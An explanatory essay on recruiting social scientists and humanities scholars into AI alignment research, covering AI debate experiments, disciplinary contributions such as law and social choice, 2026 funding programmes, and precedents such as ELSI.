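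The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is larger but harder to interpret. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, which helps explain why accuracy began below 50%. Each question had two possible answers, so if the judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the actual gain. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, only seven more than expected by chance.

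They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no real evidence of a carry-over. The group vote looks more promising. It is also the kind of result Irving and Askell hoped social scientists would contribute, because it drew on research into the wisdom of crowds.

Debate judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

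Debate therefore seems to help people, at least compared with hearing from one persuasive adviser. But the judges in these two later studies still gave the wrong answer at least 30% of the time, so their decisions would be a noisy training signal. The AI debaters also had not trained against each other until they became as convincing as possible, which was the case that mattered most to Irving and Askell.

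AI judges could also reduce the need for human ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with human-like personas were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised one AI judge's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. If developers come to rely on AI judges, psychologists may spend less time designing human judging and more time auditing AI judges.

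### Whether anyone answered the call

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), published alongside the paper, announced that the company was hiring social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Several OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and still met regularly with the workshop's leaders. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many social scientists it then hired.

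Irving later moved to Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, now introduces him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to align superintelligent AI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on the organisation's hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

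The experiments did take place, but computer scientists seem to have done much of the work. Most of the institutions listed on Carro and colleagues' paper are computing or AI departments and institutes, though the list also includes two neuroscience laboratories. The call got researchers to study people, but it is much less clear that it brought many social scientists into the field.

In 2022, some effective altruists with social science training argued that people had read too much into the paper's title. The work the paper described suited a few people with doctorates in quantitative cognitive science who had run large experiments and could program. There were perhaps two such jobs a year at most. One applicant reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research with people.

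These critics advised most social scientists who wanted to reduce the risks from AI to consider other work. Those with the ability could retrain for technical research. Others could move into governance or policy, run organisations that support researchers, or recruit and teach newcomers. The critics considered surveys of AI researchers useful but thought the field needed only a limited number. People who changed work might have to give up most of the specialised knowledge from their degrees, which the critics thought acceptable.

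Others replied that the number of advertised jobs did not show how many the world needed. Someone who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government had found sociologists extremely useful there, and thought the main difficulty was that people heard about openings through personal contacts. Another guessed that the field could absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years, but gave no calculation. A supporter of governance research said that an economist could answer some questions much faster than a generalist, such as how the supply of talented researchers affects a technology company's progress. When pressed, this supporter agreed that general skills probably mattered more than a doctorate in a particular subject.

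The critics were probably right about the job market in 2022, and their advice was sensible for a graduate choosing a career. But it has little bearing on a tenured law professor, who can start writing about AI agents without waiting for a job opening. The advice could also slow the disciplines' uptake of AI safety. If the sociologists who care most about AI safety leave to run fellowships, sociology loses the people most likely to publish on it and teach it to doctoral students.

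### What researchers want from each discipline

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, quotes Dafoe and colleagues on how disciplines could divide the work. Psychology would explain human cognition, law and policy would explain institutions, and history, sociology and anthropology would explain culture. Political science and economics would deal with "problems of information, commitment and social choice". This is a sensible starting point, but it treats every discipline as a source of facts for engineers, and some recent papers are more ambitious.

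Law has the most developed programme. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. It addresses both how a system ought to behave and how to get it to behave that way. Lawyers are well placed to help with the first question. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find the cheapest supplier, and the agent finds one that could offer a lower price by breaking a contract with somebody else. The instruction doesn't cover this case, but the law has rules on when a person may encourage another to break a contract.

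Legal rules also have a better claim to authority than a list of values written by a company, because in a democracy they come from legislatures and courts that the public can criticise and change. But laws differ between countries, leave gaps and are sometimes unjust. *Legal Alignment* presents its approach as a complement to other methods, which is reasonable, since an AI system that always obeyed the law could still do a great deal of harm where the law was missing or out of date.

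*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment should go beyond preventing harm and build systems that help people and the natural world to flourish. This makes alignment partly about what makes a life go well, a question philosophers have long debated. The paper compares the field with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness and impairment until positive psychologists began to study wellbeing, virtue and purpose.

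Psychologists can supply measures of wellbeing, but they can't settle which measure an AI system should try to increase. A system that discouraged a user from taking a risky job might raise her reported happiness while overriding something she valued more. Philosophers would need to work out when such help becomes paternalism. The comparison with psychology shows that a discipline can widen its subject, but not that developers could safely build an AI system that tries to increase wellbeing.

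Studies of debate are still the clearest example of what psychologists can do. Researchers running these studies need to know how people's prior beliefs, confidence and group discussions affect their verdicts, and psychologists have methods for measuring all of these. The work can also be cheap. Liu and colleagues planned for 400 participants, paying each $4.50 plus a bonus of 50 cents for a correct answer. These payments would total at most $2,000 before any platform fees, though the researchers' time would have cost far more.

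In economics, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading a project on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules that produce good results even when people have private information and interests of their own. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they and their colleagues will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study what a system should remember. A developer can erase an AI system's memory of a test and run the test again, which an employer can't do with an employee's memory of an audit. Economists have theories about incentives and repeated dealings between people, and the researchers will examine how these theories change when one side's memory can be erased.

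Economists and political scientists both work on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. AI developers face this problem when they collect many people's judgements and train a system to give each possible answer a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on when such methods provably break rules that a good voting system should satisfy.

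Suppose 100 people compare three answers, A, B and C, two at a time. Fifty-five prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 45 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats both B and C by 55 votes to 45, while B beats C by 100 to 0. That gives A 110 wins, B 145 and C 45. When people compare every pair equally often, the usual statistical model for turning comparisons into scores ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first even though a majority prefers A. If the developer had left out C, which was nobody's first choice, A would have come first.

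Political scientists recognise this kind of problem from elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning can change the result. They can tell developers which faults each method has and which no method can avoid. The developers would still have to decide how to apply this to systems that must respond to questions nobody has voted on. Political scientists also study persuasion, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

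Comparable alignment papers from history or literature are harder to find. One of the closest projects is "Understanding Human Storytelling through the Limits of Generative AI", led by Hoyt Long, Ari Holtzman and others and listed in Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026). Its title suggests that it uses the shortcomings of AI to learn about stories. That could reveal something about the models, but the main subject is storytelling.

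Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger argued in *A shrinking path to safety* (Edinburgh Futures Institute, 2023) that historians of technology can contribute more directly. Car designers based seat belts and crash-test dummies on the average male body, and women died or were injured at higher rates. During the pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. In both cases engineers treated safety as a technical problem and did not ask whom their tests left out.

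These examples are good evidence that narrow expertise can cause harm, but not that historians would have prevented it, since a more careful engineer might have tested the devices on more people. Vallor and Luger also say that interdisciplinary teams developed almost all of the most effective tools for AI safety, including audits and red-teaming, but they give no count. Their best point is about the aim of keeping AI in line with "our values and intentions", since technical training does not teach anyone whose values those should be.

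### Recruitment programmes in 2026

The largest recent programme open to several disciplines is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. Its funding rose from more than £15 million to £27 million. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, many more than it could pay for. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. AISI has not said how many applicants came from outside computer science and mathematics.

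The funded projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, says the project's topics include economic theory, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. The AI Security Institute also quotes a statement of support from Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University. Law, history and literature are missing from these descriptions, though the full list of grants may include work in those fields.

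The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the institute's research agenda into questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own. This is a good way to recruit, because an economist, for example, can see at once what work they might do. But the agenda is about preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, so a scholar who wants to ask whether anyone should build such systems may find that the question falls outside it.

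The project also shows how unreliable such funding can be. In February 2026, the government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to open it that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A philosopher who spent the spring finding computer science collaborators for a proposal would have had no second round to apply to.

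Smaller schemes leave some room for social research. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project, and 20 projects on risks to wider systems such as hospitals and financial markets. Some of the 20 combine social and technical research. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, includes what it calls sociotechnical integration in its programme on mathematically verified AI (*Funded projects*). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how AI agents punish one another for breaking rules, a subject with links to law and sociology.

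Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation, runs the largest of these programmes for the humanities. Seven Seas Media's *Humanities Artificial Intelligence Research Gets $11M Boost* reports that the foundation gave $11 million to 23 teams, about $480,000 each on average. The teams are supposed to use AI to study culture and use ideas from the humanities to improve AI. In 2026 the foundation added 11 short development projects, in subjects from archaeology to dance.

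Most of this money seems to support adoption. Brent Seales, who leads the programme, told Schmidt Sciences that "AI has a role in advancing the humanities". Princeton University's *Meredith Martin, Two Former Council Scholars Awarded Grants from Schmidt Sciences* (2026) describes one winner, a toolkit for finding structure in collections that combine several languages and media. Literary scholars, linguists and musicologists will probably find it useful, but it has no clear connection with alignment. The next call may encourage more exchange between the fields. According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), it offers $100,000 to $800,000 to teams led jointly by humanities and AI researchers, and the humanities scholars are expected to play an integral part in developing AI.

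Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council funds BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), which Vallor and Luger direct. By 2023 BRAID had begun a fellowship scheme that places academics with organisations outside universities, and a project with the government on generative AI and the creative industries. Its directors call their field responsible AI, which is close to AI ethics, so BRAID may recruit scholars who would not apply to do alignment research.

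People without technical training can also apply for short fellowships. GovAI, which researches AI governance, ran one in Britain from January to April 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says the fellows came from various disciplines and that some took up subjects entirely new to them. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank formerly called the Legal Priorities Project, offers similar opportunities to lawyers. Three months is long enough to write a paper and meet people in the field, which matters a great deal if the epidemic model is right.

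All the available figures for these programmes cover money, applications and awards. None of the programmes appears to have published how many articles on AI safety its grant holders from law, the humanities or the social sciences have written, or how many permanent posts resulted. This is unsurprising for the Alignment Project, which announced its first grants only in February 2026, because social science articles are slow to appear. BRAID and the fellowships have run long enough to publish such counts. Funders could make the counting easier by recording each applicant's department and asking again five years later.

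### Five strategies and their precedents

Genetics, nanotechnology and internet research offer precedents for five ways of bringing a discipline into a new subject: reserving part of a research budget, setting up centres, publishing in existing journals, founding new ones and creating academic posts.

Reserving a share of the budget is the approach with the longest record. It has sustained ELSI research for decades, while the American nanotechnology programme, which had no such rule, spent a smaller share on social research. The table applies both programmes' shares to the £27 million Alignment Project and the $160 million Resolution grant. The figures are based on an assumed cost of £100,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, and an assumed average of £450,000 for each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants.

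| Share reserved | Alignment Project | Average-sized grants | Years of one researcher's time | Resolution grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, US nanotechnology in 2009 | £729,000 | 1.6 | 7.3 | $4.3 million |
| 3%, early ELSI | £810,000 | 1.8 | 8.1 | $4.8 million |
| 5%, later ELSI | £1.35 million | 3.0 | 13.5 | $8.0 million |

Even the highest share of the Alignment Project would support only four researchers for a little over three years. ELSI started with a similar sum in 1990, but that was worth much more then, and the money came every year. A reserved share works by building up over time, so 5% of a single round of grants would achieve very little.

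Which disciplines count towards the share also matters. At the average grant size, three projects in economics or cognitive science would use up the 5%, and the Alignment Project may well have funded that many already. ELSI had this problem as its money went increasingly to research that resembled medicine. A funder that wanted lawyers and historians would have to reserve money for law and history by name, and use application forms that suit people who make arguments rather than collect data.

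The comparison with ELSI also makes AI safety look better than it should. NIH reserved 5% of its entire genome research budget for ELSI, while these calculations take 5% of safety funding alone. The equivalent for AI would be the same share of what companies and governments spend on building the systems, which is far more than the total funding for safety.

Dedicated centres, such as those for ELSI and nanotechnology, are better at connecting and training people. An AI safety centre could put lawyers in the same building as people who train models. But the Arizona nanotechnology centre probably wasn't responsible for the growth of its field. A centre can also become the only place in a university where anyone studies the subject, which leaves the disciplines unchanged.

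Scholars can start publishing on AI safety in existing journals without waiting for a funder. If law reviews favour papers that build on familiar literature, as the journals in Teplitskiy and colleagues' data did, a lawyer would do better to present an article on AI agents as a problem in agency law than as a contribution to AI alignment. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading humanities journal, already publishes papers on AI safety when their arguments suit the journal. Such papers may reach colleagues who would never read a safety journal.

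This approach makes the work's connection to alignment less clear. The article on agency law may never use the word "alignment", so AI researchers and anyone counting alignment papers may miss it. Authors may also leave out the parts of the problem that fit their discipline badly, such as what to do about a system that can copy itself. Posting a preprint and presenting at a computer science conference would make the work easier to find, although few departments outside computer science give much credit for either.

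A new journal can publish papers that don't fit existing journals, but it lacks their status. Internet researchers had a journal of their own from 1995, but the leading communication journals still gave the internet little space. An economist whose tenure depends on publishing in five established journals would gain almost nothing from publishing in a new one on AI safety. Someone in a discipline that judges people mainly by their books could publish there without much harm to their career, because articles matter less. A special issue of an established journal would take less effort than a new journal and would test whether enough good papers exist.

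Of the ways to recruit these disciplines, creating academic posts that reward work on AI safety has the strongest rationale but the least direct evidence. The Association of Internet Researchers had a lively community but attracted few economists or psychologists, probably because joining did little for their careers. People in permanent posts, such as those in the London School of Economics' media programme, can supervise doctorates and sit on hiring committees, which grant holders on short contracts seldom can. Nobody has compared similar departments with and without such posts, so universities may create them only where interest is already growing.

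The details of a post matter as much as its title. If a law school hires someone in AI safety but counts only articles on contract and tort towards promotion, that person will sensibly write about those subjects instead. The school would have to state in advance that it will credit work with computer scientists, and send that work to referees who understand it. It would also need to promise to pay the salary when outside money runs out. Vallor's position at Edinburgh, the Baillie Gifford Professorship in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence, shows that a university can create a senior post for this kind of work. A comparable chair in law or history, with alignment in its description, would be a modest expense for any of the funders in the Alignment Project.
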